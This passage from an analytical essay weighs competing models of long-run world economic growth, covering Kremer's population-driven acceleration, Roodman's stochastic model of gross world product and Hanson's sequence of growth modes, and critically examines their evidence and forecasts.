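| −2.1 (twentieth-century US) | −0.03 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Coefficient Giving concludes that acceleration is plausible even at the pessimistic value, because one-third is at the high end for land's share. Kremer uses one-tenth as an illustration when he adds tools and buildings to the model. Garfinkel is right that growth in the bottom row is not strictly hyperbolic. But the dispute is about whether growth accelerates, and Roodman points out in his reply that it does for any B above zero. A figure from modern research and development also may not apply to farmers who improved their methods by trial and error.

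A φ below 1 implies that if a much larger planet had held as many people in 10,000 BCE as are alive today, those hunter-gatherers would soon have seen faster progress than the modern world has, because so many easy inventions were still to be made. Few historians would expect that of people without writing, cities or universities, though Garfinkel admits that the example stretches the theory somewhat unfairly.

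### The regions that rising seas cut off

World totals provide only one history for testing the theory. Kremer found another test. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas, which flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between five parts of the world. If each region had to rely on its own inventors, and all began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions should have advanced faster. The table gives his figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, alongside the densities his model predicts.

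| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population,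 the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

Kremer sees a similar pattern in places that were less isolated. Britain fell behind the European mainland after losing its land bridge around 5500 BCE, and later immigrants brought farming and metalworking.

The model predicts population densities less well than it predicts their ranking. Kremer chose research productivity so that the model would match the Old World's density, and it then predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas. Many scholars prefer higher population estimates for the Americas, which would widen the gap. The research productivity he needed is also about six times the value implied by his main regression. If he instead assumes 10 million people in 10,000 BCE and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 people per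 square kilometre.

The model is extremely sensitive here because it puts the Old World of 1500 very close to its finite-time singularity, the date at which predicted population becomes infinite. With the same research productivity and a starting population 1% larger, the formula puts that date at about 1460. Kremer acknowledges the sensitivity and calls his assumptions heroic. The ranking is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

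Even the ranking rests on five regions that differed in more than size. Coefficient Giving notes that Eurasia seems to have had a better supply of plants and animals suited to farming than Australia did, which could by itself explain why Australians did not develop agriculture. The odds of 1 in 120 do not rule this out, because they test Kremer's theory only against pure chance, not against another cause that also favours large landmasses. Tasmania is harder to explain this way, because neither Tasmanians nor mainland Australians farmed, yet the Tasmanians had simpler tools. Climate does not seem to explain the difference either, since most of Tasmania has a fairly favourable climate while much of the mainland is desert. This one comparison suggests that population or isolation mattered apart from crops, but it is little evidence for a theory of world history.

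### Testing whether technology raised population or income

Ashraf and Galor tested the Malthusian assumption behind Kremer's model by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. If the assumption holds, places with better techniques or more productive land should have had denser populations but similar incomes.

Dense populations may themselves have produced technology, as Kremer argues, so simply comparing technology and density would not be enough. Ashraf and Galor needed differences in technology that population had not caused. They used the date at which each region took up farming, reasoning that an early start gave people longer to make further advances. Some hidden factor might have influenced both that date and later population, so they traced the date back to the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate.

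Better technology and more productive land both had a significant positive effect on population density in all three years. Their effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ashraf and Galor found the same pattern after controlling for latitude, access to waterways, tropical climate and distance from the leading economies. They also found that places whose technology improved more between 1000 BCE and 1 CE had faster growth in population density over the next thousand years, but their incomes hardly responded.

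The study's finding on population density is stronger than its finding on income. Many early income figures assume that people lived near subsistence, so the data might show little effect on income even if technology had made some places moderately richer. The study also leaves open whether more people led to faster invention. Its method gives some support to the rival account of the isolated regions, because it uses differences in native species to explain why some places were ahead.

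### China and the role of invention

The best-known difficulty for the theory is that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Garfinkel writes that early modern China was about as advanced as Britain and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians typically find negligible technological progress there in that period, while Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions.

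Kremer answers first that ideas cross borders, so Britain could draw on inventions from the whole Old World, including China's. He also argues that research productivity may depend on income and institutions. If a country has more people for some reason other than better technology, such as a custom of larger families, each person has less land and a lower income. If poorer people invent less, the larger country may produce fewer ideas in total. When land's share of output is one-third, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income.

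The same effect need not stop growth from accelerating over time. In a Malthusian economy, population grows because technology has improved, so income per person stays level and each person remains as inventive as before. Good and bad institutions come and go, and Kremer expects their effects to average out over millennia, even if they dominate any comparison between two countries in a given century.

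One commenter on Garfinkel's essay argues that China would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, a small gap on the scale of ten thousand years. Garfinkel replies that there is a near-consensus among economic historians that China was not heading towards industrialisation. He cites estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter.

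He also doubts that invention drove much growth before industrialization. He attributes China's growth between 200 and 1800 largely to fast-ripening rice from Champa, in present-day Vietnam, to American crops such as maize, and to terracing hills and draining marshes for new fields. Roodman replies that economists define technology as anything that raises output from given resources, including institutions, and that more people means more societies trying out different arrangements. Borrowed crops fit a theory of nonrival ideas quite well, since one region can plant a rice variety without stopping another from doing so. But American maize reached China because ships had crossed the Atlantic, and nobody could have predicted the timing from the number of Chinese inventors.

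If defenders of the theory treat a lead of several centuries as random variation, population size may help explain why industrialisation became more likely over the millennia, but it cannot explain why it began in Britain or why it began in the eighteenth century.

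## A statistical model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Kremer's regressions used population. In 2020 Roodman fitted a model of the same family to gross world product, which he considers a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. He posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026. It is the most careful statistical case for continuous acceleration, although the model partly fails a test in the paper.

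Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that experts forecast better when they consider how similar cases turned out (the outside view) as well as the details of the case itself (the inside view). The inside view of this century is that population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman wanted an outside view, so he asked how the growth rate has tended to change as the world economy has become larger.

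### Why shocks belong inside the model

Most earlier researchers drew a smooth curve through the data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, for example, fits world output from 1 CE to 1973 with a constant divided by the square of the number of years remaining until mid-2005. Output on that curve becomes infinite in 2005, but the world economy actually grew by less than 5% that year.

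On such a curve, output depends only on the date, so a plague that halves output in one century doesn't change expected output in the next. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, shocks have lasting effects. With a feedback exponent of 0.55, an economy that falls 30% below its path also grows 18% more slowly, say at 0.41% a year instead of 0.5%, so it drops further behind. A lucky century brings all later growth forward. Small early shocks can therefore move an economic take-off by thousands of years, which a fixed curve with evenly scattered errors doesn't capture.

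Kremer avoided part of the problem by explaining growth in each period from the population at its start. Roodman argues that this is still inconsistent. Suppose growth over five years equals s × y^B plus a random shock. Over ten years the rule applies twice, and the first shock changes y, which changes growth in the second five years. The correct rule for ten years is therefore more complicated than the rule for five, but Kremer's method uses the same simple rule for periods of every length. This matters because the gaps between observations in Roodman's data range from 5,000 years at the start to nine at the end.

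### The equation

Roodman's solution is to make the steps infinitely short, so that shocks occur at every moment and feed into all later growth:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The first term is the feedback. Dividing it by Y gives s × Y^B, the growth formula used throughout this debate. The second term is a gain or loss at a constant percentage rate, as when tools wear out or people forget techniques. The last term represents chance, with dW a step in a random walk, independent of earlier steps. If the size of the economy doesn't change, the typical total of the shocks over 100 years is ten times that over one year, because shocks partly cancel over time.

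| Parameter | What it sets | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | General pace of growth | 0.000147 | 0.000058 |
| B | How strongly growth depends on size | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| δ | Constant gain or loss | −0.000034 | 0.000127 |
| σ | Size of the shocks | 0.0046 | 0.0009 |

At this value of B, a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 3.6, and a doubling multiplies it by about 1.46. The estimate of δ is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

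The equation is easier to solve when written in terms of X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls by the same amount every year, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. With shocks and depreciation, X follows a process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that was later used in finance to model interest rates. The solution gives the probability distribution of output any number of years after a known starting point, so the same formula applies to a gap of 5,000 years and a gap of nine.

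Roodman then searched for the parameter values under which the observed series is most probable, taking each figure as the starting point for the next. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are uncertain. To check the method, he applied it to simulated histories whose true B he knew. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. This comparison gives his method an advantage because he generated the histories from his own equation.

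He chose the form of the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. The estimates suggest that it does. They imply that chance would typically have moved output by about 0.5% in the year 10,000 BCE and by about 10% in 2019, but in his data, world output since 1950 has never grown by more than 7.3% or fallen by more than 0.7% in a year.

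### How the estimates vary with the data

The table shows the estimates of B for different versions of the data. The last column gives the date by which output becomes infinite in half of the futures the model implies from the end of the series.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–2019, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, but every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
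| 1 million BCE–2019, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, but every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with early output up to 63% lower | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with early output up to 2.7 times as high | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first version. Yearly output tends to return to its trend after a boom or slump, which would make growth seem to depend less on size than it does over longer periods. He starts in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures rely even more on guesswork, and because he thinks technology began to spread in its modern way only after language emerged 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

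B is well above zero in every row, so the finding of acceleration doesn't depend on these choices. The projected date is more sensitive to them. It is 2031 if the preferred series stops in 2000, and adding the next nineteen years of data makes it sixteen years later, 2047. With DeLong's figures, the date has already passed.

The two rows with altered early output are a weaker check than they seem. Roodman raised or lowered all the ancient figures together, adjusting the older ones more, so the growth rates between neighbouring dates barely changed. An error in a single figure, such as the population in 1 CE, would change the pattern of early growth more.

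Roodman also compared his model with one in which growth is exponential apart from shocks, and decisively rejected the exponential version. But no one in this dispute argues that growth kept to a single rate. As with Kremer's regressions, a series of eras with different growth rates, or a single break in the rate, could also produce a positive B.

The same equation gives a B of 0.56 for world population, about half of Kremer's estimate, and a median date of 2175. It fails for income per person, where the estimated B is 1.7 and income becomes infinite before 6600 BCE in the median simulated history. With only one variable, the model cannot produce income that stays near subsistence for thousands of years, as it does under Malthusian population growth, and then rises.

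### Simulated histories

The fitted equation can generate alternative histories of world output. Roodman ran 10,000 of them, each starting from the output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, and changed the parameters slightly each time to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. In a smaller set of twenty, one history reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the histories that reach it early, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner.

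From this starting point, the model's median date for infinite output is 1527, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is less than one in 100 million. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the real path is unremarkable by the model's standards. Roodman's abstract emphasises this result, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The simulated take-offs are spread over many thousands of years, so a path can differ greatly from the typical one and still be near the middle. Roodman also compared the simulations with the same history he had used to estimate the parameters.

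When the model starts from 2019 output instead, the median date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The range accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by a colleague, restates the result as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

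When Roodman fits the model to a longer series, with yearly modern data and all the older figures back to 1 million BCE, it gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at that date never takes off. He offers two explanations. One is that humanity may have been very lucky, and only the descendants of a lucky species could be studying the question. The other is that the model is seriously incomplete, which he says it surely is.

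### Predicting each date from earlier data

A harder test is to predict data the model was not fitted to. Roodman fitted the model to the figures up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and found the percentile at which actual output in 1820 fell among them. He repeated this for each of the 14 dates in the series from 1600 to 2019. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and no result should help predict the next.

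Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though each prediction was based partly on the fast growth before it. If the results were independent, the chance of output exceeding the 90th percentile at any three given dates would be one in a thousand. The last four points, from 1990 onward, are all at low percentiles. A formal test on the full data also rejects independence (p = 0.007).

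The parameters show how large these misses are. The table compares the growth rate that the preferred estimates imply at the start of each period, without shocks, with growth in Roodman's data.

| Period | Growth implied by the model (% a year) | Growth in the data (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 1000–500 BCE | 0.078 | 0.14 |
| 1–200 CE | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1500–1600 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
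| 1700–1820 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| From 2019 | 7.1 | – |

Between 1870 and 1913, the economy grew three times as fast as the model implies for an economy of its size. Growth peaked at about 4.9% a year in the 1960s and then slowed, while the rate implied by the model kept rising and passed actual growth in the 1980s. For 2019, the model implies growth of about 7% a year, but output actually grew by 2.9%. This gap is much of the reason the model reaches infinite output as soon as 2047. By the formula in the first section, with B at 0.55, an economy growing at 7.1% a year is about 25 years from infinite output, while one growing at 2.9% is about 62 years away.

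Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model cannot fully account for the size and suddenness of the Industrial Revolution. This is a substantial concession to those who see history as separate eras or a single break. Continuous acceleration was appealing partly because, on a suitably scaled graph, the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. The test indicates that the industrial deviation was not small. The low points since 1990 support the steady-growth reading, though they cannot show whether the slowdown is permanent or, as Roodman suggests it might be, a pause lasting a century or so.

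With so few ancient data points, the estimates stabilize only around 1500, so there are no reliable predictions to check before then. The test therefore cannot distinguish a gradual acceleration between early farming and 1500 from a flat growth rate, or show whether farming itself brought a sudden change.

### When output produces technology

Roodman argues that the one-variable equation has a basis in economic theory because it is closely related to the standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s. In that model, workers, capital (buildings and machines) and technology produce output. People consume most of the output and invest the rest in more capital, which gradually wears out. Later versions add human capital, meaning skills and education. The model assumes, without explaining why, that labour and technology grow at fixed rates. These rates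 determine how fast the economy grows in the long run, so the model assumes steady growth too.

The assumption is hard to defend over thousands of years, because richer societies spend more on research and, for most of history, more food meant more people. Roodman therefore lets output add to every input, including technology. His simplest example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. As in the earlier thought experiment about duplicating an economy, doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again.

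Suppose each input increases over a generation by as many units as the economy produced in a year at the start of that generation. All four inputs go from 1 to 2, so output rises from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times the output to invest, each input then gains 4 units and reaches 6, which raises output to 6 × 6 = 36. The table continues for one more generation and adds a case in which technology never improves.

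| Generation | Each input | Output | Increase in output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold | 4 |
| 4 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. When investment also improves technology, output grows by a larger factor in each generation than in the one before.

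The example also gives a value for B. If each input is at level x, output is x². The inputs grow by an amount proportional to output, so their percentage growth is proportional to x²/x = x, the square root of output. Output grows at twice that percentage, so its growth rate is also proportional to the square root of output. B is therefore 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates from history. He infers that, over the very long run, a given amount of output spent on innovation has added roughly the same amount to technology, however advanced technology already was. This inference does not account for limits on land, which mattered a great deal to farming societies.

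In the general version, inputs can wear out, receive different shares of investment, and become easier or harder to improve as technology advances. Roodman shows that if some output is invested in every input, growth can continue at a constant positive rate only if the parameters satisfy an exact equality. Otherwise, the inputs typically either shrink towards zero or become infinite in a finite time.

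Roodman illustrates this with two simulated economies that have many people but little technology or capital. They differ only in their starting levels of technology, capital and human capital, which are 0.03107 units in the first and 0.03117 in the second. The first economy declines permanently, while the second barely changes for a long time, then grows faster and faster and explodes around 1800. He chose the second starting level to produce that date, so the date isn't evidence for the model, but the simulation shows that the same rules can generate long stagnation followed by a sudden take-off.

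Explosion remains possible even when ideas get harder to find. Roodman measures how much harder they get with an exponent like Kremer's φ, but applied to output spent on innovation instead of the number of people. In his illustrative economy, instability persists for any value above −9. The American data behind the earlier estimate of −2.1 suggest a value of about −3 on this measure. At that value, each advance makes the next much more expensive, but growing output pays for more research.

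The argument is weaker for the present than for the distant past. Coefficient Giving argues that over most of the last 10,000 years, higher output increased labour, capital and technology together. In the late nineteenth century, the demographic transition broke the link from output to population. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, according to this account, so growth stopped accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that in the most plausible models, where ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. These models therefore fit both the long acceleration and its end around 1880.

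Roodman's mathematics allows for this, because steady growth can be stable if at least one important input grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. The explanation reconciles the feedback theory with the low points since 1990, but it also weakens the case for 2047, since the one-variable equation assumes that the feedback is as strong now as it was on average over the whole period. For the old pattern to resume, output would again have to produce more people, or more of something that does their work.

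### Depletable resources and the meaning of infinity

In the economies described so far, natural resources are fixed in quantity, which slows growth but doesn't prevent explosion. Roodman also simulated an economy that can use up its resources. They start plentiful and renew by 0.1% a year, as sunlight replenishes forests and soils, but production destroys some in proportion to output. Resources account for only a tenth of the contribution of the non-technology inputs.

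At first the economy is so small that resources accumulate, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. The feedback that then makes output surge also makes damage to resources far exceed their renewal, and the stock of resources plummets. Because the model multiplies its inputs together, output falls to zero when resources do, however much technology and capital remain.

Roodman hopes that this scenario is unrealistic. In the simulation, each unit of output always does the same damage, whereas real people could change their behaviour, for example by switching to cleaner energy. Growth in the simulation accelerates for millennia, but output never becomes infinite. Roodman uses this result to answer the objection that any accelerating model must be wrong because it predicts infinite output.

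He does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other date. Like *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, he takes the infinity to mean that something the model leaves out will start to matter. The omitted factors include resources, changes in behaviour and the delays in spreading inventions mentioned earlier. They would still allow an enormous increase in output, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of one. He concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could rise or fall sharply.

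The data support the upward tendency better than the collapse. Roodman estimated the parameters behind the upward tendency from world output, though they fit the last two centuries poorly. He set the rate of resource damage by hand, and his series since 10,000 BCE contains nothing like a worldwide collapse. The simulation shows that explosive growth could destroy the resources it depends on, but not how likely that is.

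## The view that growth came in separate eras of steady growth

Roodman's model could not account for how fast the world economy grew in the nineteenth century. On the separate-eras view, the main events of economic history are breaks like this, when a new growth mode takes over from an old one. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) turned the familiar story of hunting, farming and industry into a mathematical model, which he kept revising until the end of 2000. Roodman credits him as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

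### Hanson's two equations

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. For dates since 10,000 BCE he took DeLong's preferred series, which includes the correction for new goods. For earlier dates he replaced Deevey's guesses with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE.

His first equation adds up several exponentials:

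Y(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Y is world output at time t. Each term is a growth mode that doubles every D years, and c sets its size at the starting date. A fast mode can begin very small and still overtake a slow one because it doubles more often.

Three terms fit the data poorly, so Hanson used four. The extra one, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning. It seems to be needed only because the economy moved from farming to industry more slowly than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a second equation, which combines two modes, x and y, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Economists use this form to describe how easily one thing can replace another:

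C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a determines how sharp the transition is. When a = 1, the equation is a simple sum, as if the old and new economies existed side by side without affecting each other. When a is above 1, the two modes are substitutes, and the total stays close to the larger one, so growth switches quickly to the new rate. When a is between 0 and 1, they are complements: each makes the other more productive, and growth speeds up gradually. Hanson combined hunting and farming using one value of a, then combined the result with industry using another.

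The table gives the results of both equations, with his counts of doublings converted into multiples.

| Equation | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the largest mode | Growth in output due to the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three modes (CES) | Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 480-fold | – |
| | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 190-fold | 250-fold |
| | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 CE | 590-fold by 2000 | 140-fold |
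| Sum of four | Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 420-fold | – |
| | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 180-fold | 270-fold |
| | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 CE | 9-fold | 15-fold |
| | Industry | 15 | 1903 CE | 80-fold by 2000 | 4-fold |

Hanson prefers the three-mode version, though the two versions fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8% by his measure. The best smooth hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

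### Why the change to industry was smoother

The estimated power is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson concludes that farming mostly replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming. This is historically plausible, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

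The value of a affects how quickly each transition happens. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). This weight rises quickly once y catches up with x if a is large, but barely moves even with a large change in the ratio of y to x if a is close to zero. With Hanson's estimates, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years, or less than three farming doublings, to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the hunting rate and the farming rate. The same change between farming and industry takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy doublings at the full industrial rate.

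This slow transition explains why the table shows industry becoming the larger mode only in 2020. In the three-mode version, the world economy of 2000 was less than halfway from the farming rate to the industrial rate, so it doubled about every 14 years instead of every six. Given the 2020 date, "farming" and "industry" can't be literal names for the two modes, because most of the world's output had come from outside agriculture long before then.

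Hanson suggests that the new mode might be science, or more broadly the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. He considers this only weak evidence. With measures that double at such different rates, it is easy to find one that matches the growth rate of the new mode.

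### Why a new mode is hard to see at first

If each growth mode has its own steady rate, the next mode could already exist but be too small to notice in total output. Suppose an old economy produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector produces one unit a year and doubles every 15 years. The table shows their combined output.

| Year | Old economy | New sector | New sector's share | Growth of the total (% a year) |
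|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| 60 | 1,047 | 16 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| 90 | 1,072 | 64 | 5.6% | 0.34 |
| 120 | 1,097 | 256 | 19% | 0.96 |
| 150 | 1,122 | 1,024 | 48% | 2.3 |
| 180 | 1,149 | 4,096 | 78% | 3.7 |

The new sector grows at the same pace throughout. For the first sixty years it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to total growth, which is far too little to detect in historical estimates. Ninety years later it is nearly half the economy. Someone who looked only at the total would see growth stay steady for a long time and then rise suddenly, though anyone who measured the new sector separately could have predicted the rise.

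Most fast-growing sectors slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy. Hanson explains the rare exceptions by arguing that a new mode of growth needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming may have required enough hunters living close together, and industry enough farmers. Size therefore matters in his account, as it does in Kremer's, but only at a few thresholds, and a larger economy does not grow faster between them.

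### From the past transitions to the next one

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. He first estimates its date from how much the economy grew before each new mode took over. Output grew by a factor of about 480 under hunting and about 190 under farming. It had already grown by a factor of 590 under industry when he was writing, so by this measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings after a mode becomes the largest gives 2067 and 2075 instead.

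Hanson then asks how much faster the next mode would be. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives doubling times of 9 and 16 days for the next mode. He also includes an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years. The table shows the doubling time each past speed-up would imply for the next mode.

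| If the next speed-up matches the change from | Next doubling time, three modes | Next doubling time, sum of four |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 2.1 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | – |
| Farming to the unnamed mode | – | 1 year |
| The unnamed mode to industry | – | 4 years |

Even a transition as gradual as the industrial one would be over quickly at these speeds. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson gives an example in which the world economy grows by 6% in 2040 and 8% in 2042. Growth then rises to 14%, 50%, 150% and finally 500% in 2046. Finney asked how this fitted with another of Hanson's essays, which concluded that the economy takes a long time to absorb even widely useful technologies like the computer. Hanson suggests that the next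 mode could come from machines that can do almost all human work, since wages make up most of the world's income.

To test his equations, Hanson fitted them to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and it rose 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only a 22-fold rise. Its industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost right, but it had industry becoming the largest mode forty years too late. The sum of four exponentials did well, although Hanson already knew the twentieth-century figures when he chose his equations.

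The version he prefers has fit less well in the years since. It implies world growth of nearly 6% in 2026, about twice the International Monetary Fund's forecast. DeLong's correction for new goods would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year on average, so it doesn't explain the gap.

### How little two transitions can show

In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days within the next century. The main reason for caution is that two speed-ups are very weak evidence about the range of possible speed-ups. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval for the next one runs from growth half as fast as today's to more than 60,000 times as fast. Adding the change from brain growth to hunting narrows this to between about 40 and 760 times as fast, but that treats animal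 brain size and human economic output as the same kind of quantity, which is hard to justify.

The speed-ups also depend on the choice of equation. A sum of four exponentials fits history about as well as the three-mode version, but it allows a next doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to four years.

The only data for the hunting era before 10,000 BCE are Hanson's two population estimates. They are consistent with steady growth, since population doubles about every 220,000 years between the first and the second and about every 250,000 years from then to 10,000 BCE. However, three points are a weak test, and the genetic study that Hanson relied on found only that it could not rule out exponential growth. *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list post, reproduces a table from an earlier version of his paper in which output doubles every 130,000 years during the hunting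 era and grows only about 40-fold. The finding that the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode therefore depends on which guesses about prehistory he used.

The pattern also has little theory behind it. If a new mode of growth needs an economy of a certain size, the thresholds need not be evenly spaced, and the speed-ups need not be similar. Cold Takes makes this point but still calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

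### The dispute over extra parameters

A reader who defended continuous acceleration in reply to Garfinkel's essay objected that a series of exponentials has an unfair advantage in fitting the data. Each of Hanson's equations has eight adjustable numbers, while Roodman's model has four, including one for the size of the shocks. A line with two bends will follow a scatter of points more closely than a straight line, whether or not the bends are real. Each extra number could also have taken many values, so any particular set of dates and growth rates is less likely to be right before one looks at the data. Hanson also compared his equations only with a smooth hyperbola, and not with Roodman's model, which allows for lasting shocks and is harder to outperform.

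The same reader argues that three steady eras fit the figures after 1500 very badly. In Roodman's series, growth rises in each successive period between 1700 and 1913, which looks like acceleration rather than a switch between two steady rates. Hanson's three-mode version can fit these figures only because it makes the change to industry last more than four centuries. It therefore also describes accelerating growth for nearly the whole period with good data.

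Garfinkel accepts the point about parameters, but he thinks historians have grounds for separating the eras that don't depend on estimates of world output. Hunter-gatherers who moved from place to place could not accumulate much capital. Farmers could clear land, keep draft animals and breed better crops. Industrial societies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Each kind of economy may well have had its own range of possible growth rates.

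He also sees no reason why a change from one kind of economy to another should look like a sum of two exponentials, especially worldwide, since new methods spread unevenly. After 1500, maize and potatoes from the Americas gave the Old World a boost that may never be repeated.

His critic answers that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely, because the changes would all have to happen at about the same time. If they came at random times, growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel replies that they did happen within the same few centuries and that historians see causal links between them, though he admits that these accounts are never entirely satisfying. Without better data, he considers separate eras at least about as plausible as a noisy acceleration.

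The case for a separate era is stronger for farming than for industry. Even the critic accepts that growth could change abruptly when people begin to grow more food than they find. He knows of no equally simple mechanism for industry.

A model of eras could also use fewer parameters. Another participant in these debates sketched one with five, in which the length and speed-up of every era are drawn from the same probability distributions. This would answer much of the complaint about complexity, but researchers would still have to estimate those distributions from two transitions.

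### Hanson's later versions

Hanson has changed several details since 2000. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he gives industry a doubling time of about 15 years, so it grows only 60 times as fast as farming did. He predicts that a speed-up of between 60- and 250-fold would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter times fit the six-year doubling time of his earlier model.

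Hanson is more cautious in that article about whether the pattern will hold, and writes that it would be foolish to expect all patterns to continue but also foolish to ignore them. He wrote afterwards that the article's opening sentence, in which he "expects" a change more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions, was too bold. His last draft had said that such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

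In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson makes a larger revision to the farming transition. He assumes it was about as smooth as the industrial one, with growth accelerating from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. He cites archaeologists' reports that stone-tipped spears appeared 200,000 years earlier than they had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had many features of later farming villages. These finds fit a gradual change and are hard to reconcile with the sharp transition he estimated in 2000. But they don't measure growth rates, and continuous acceleration would also predict a gradual change.

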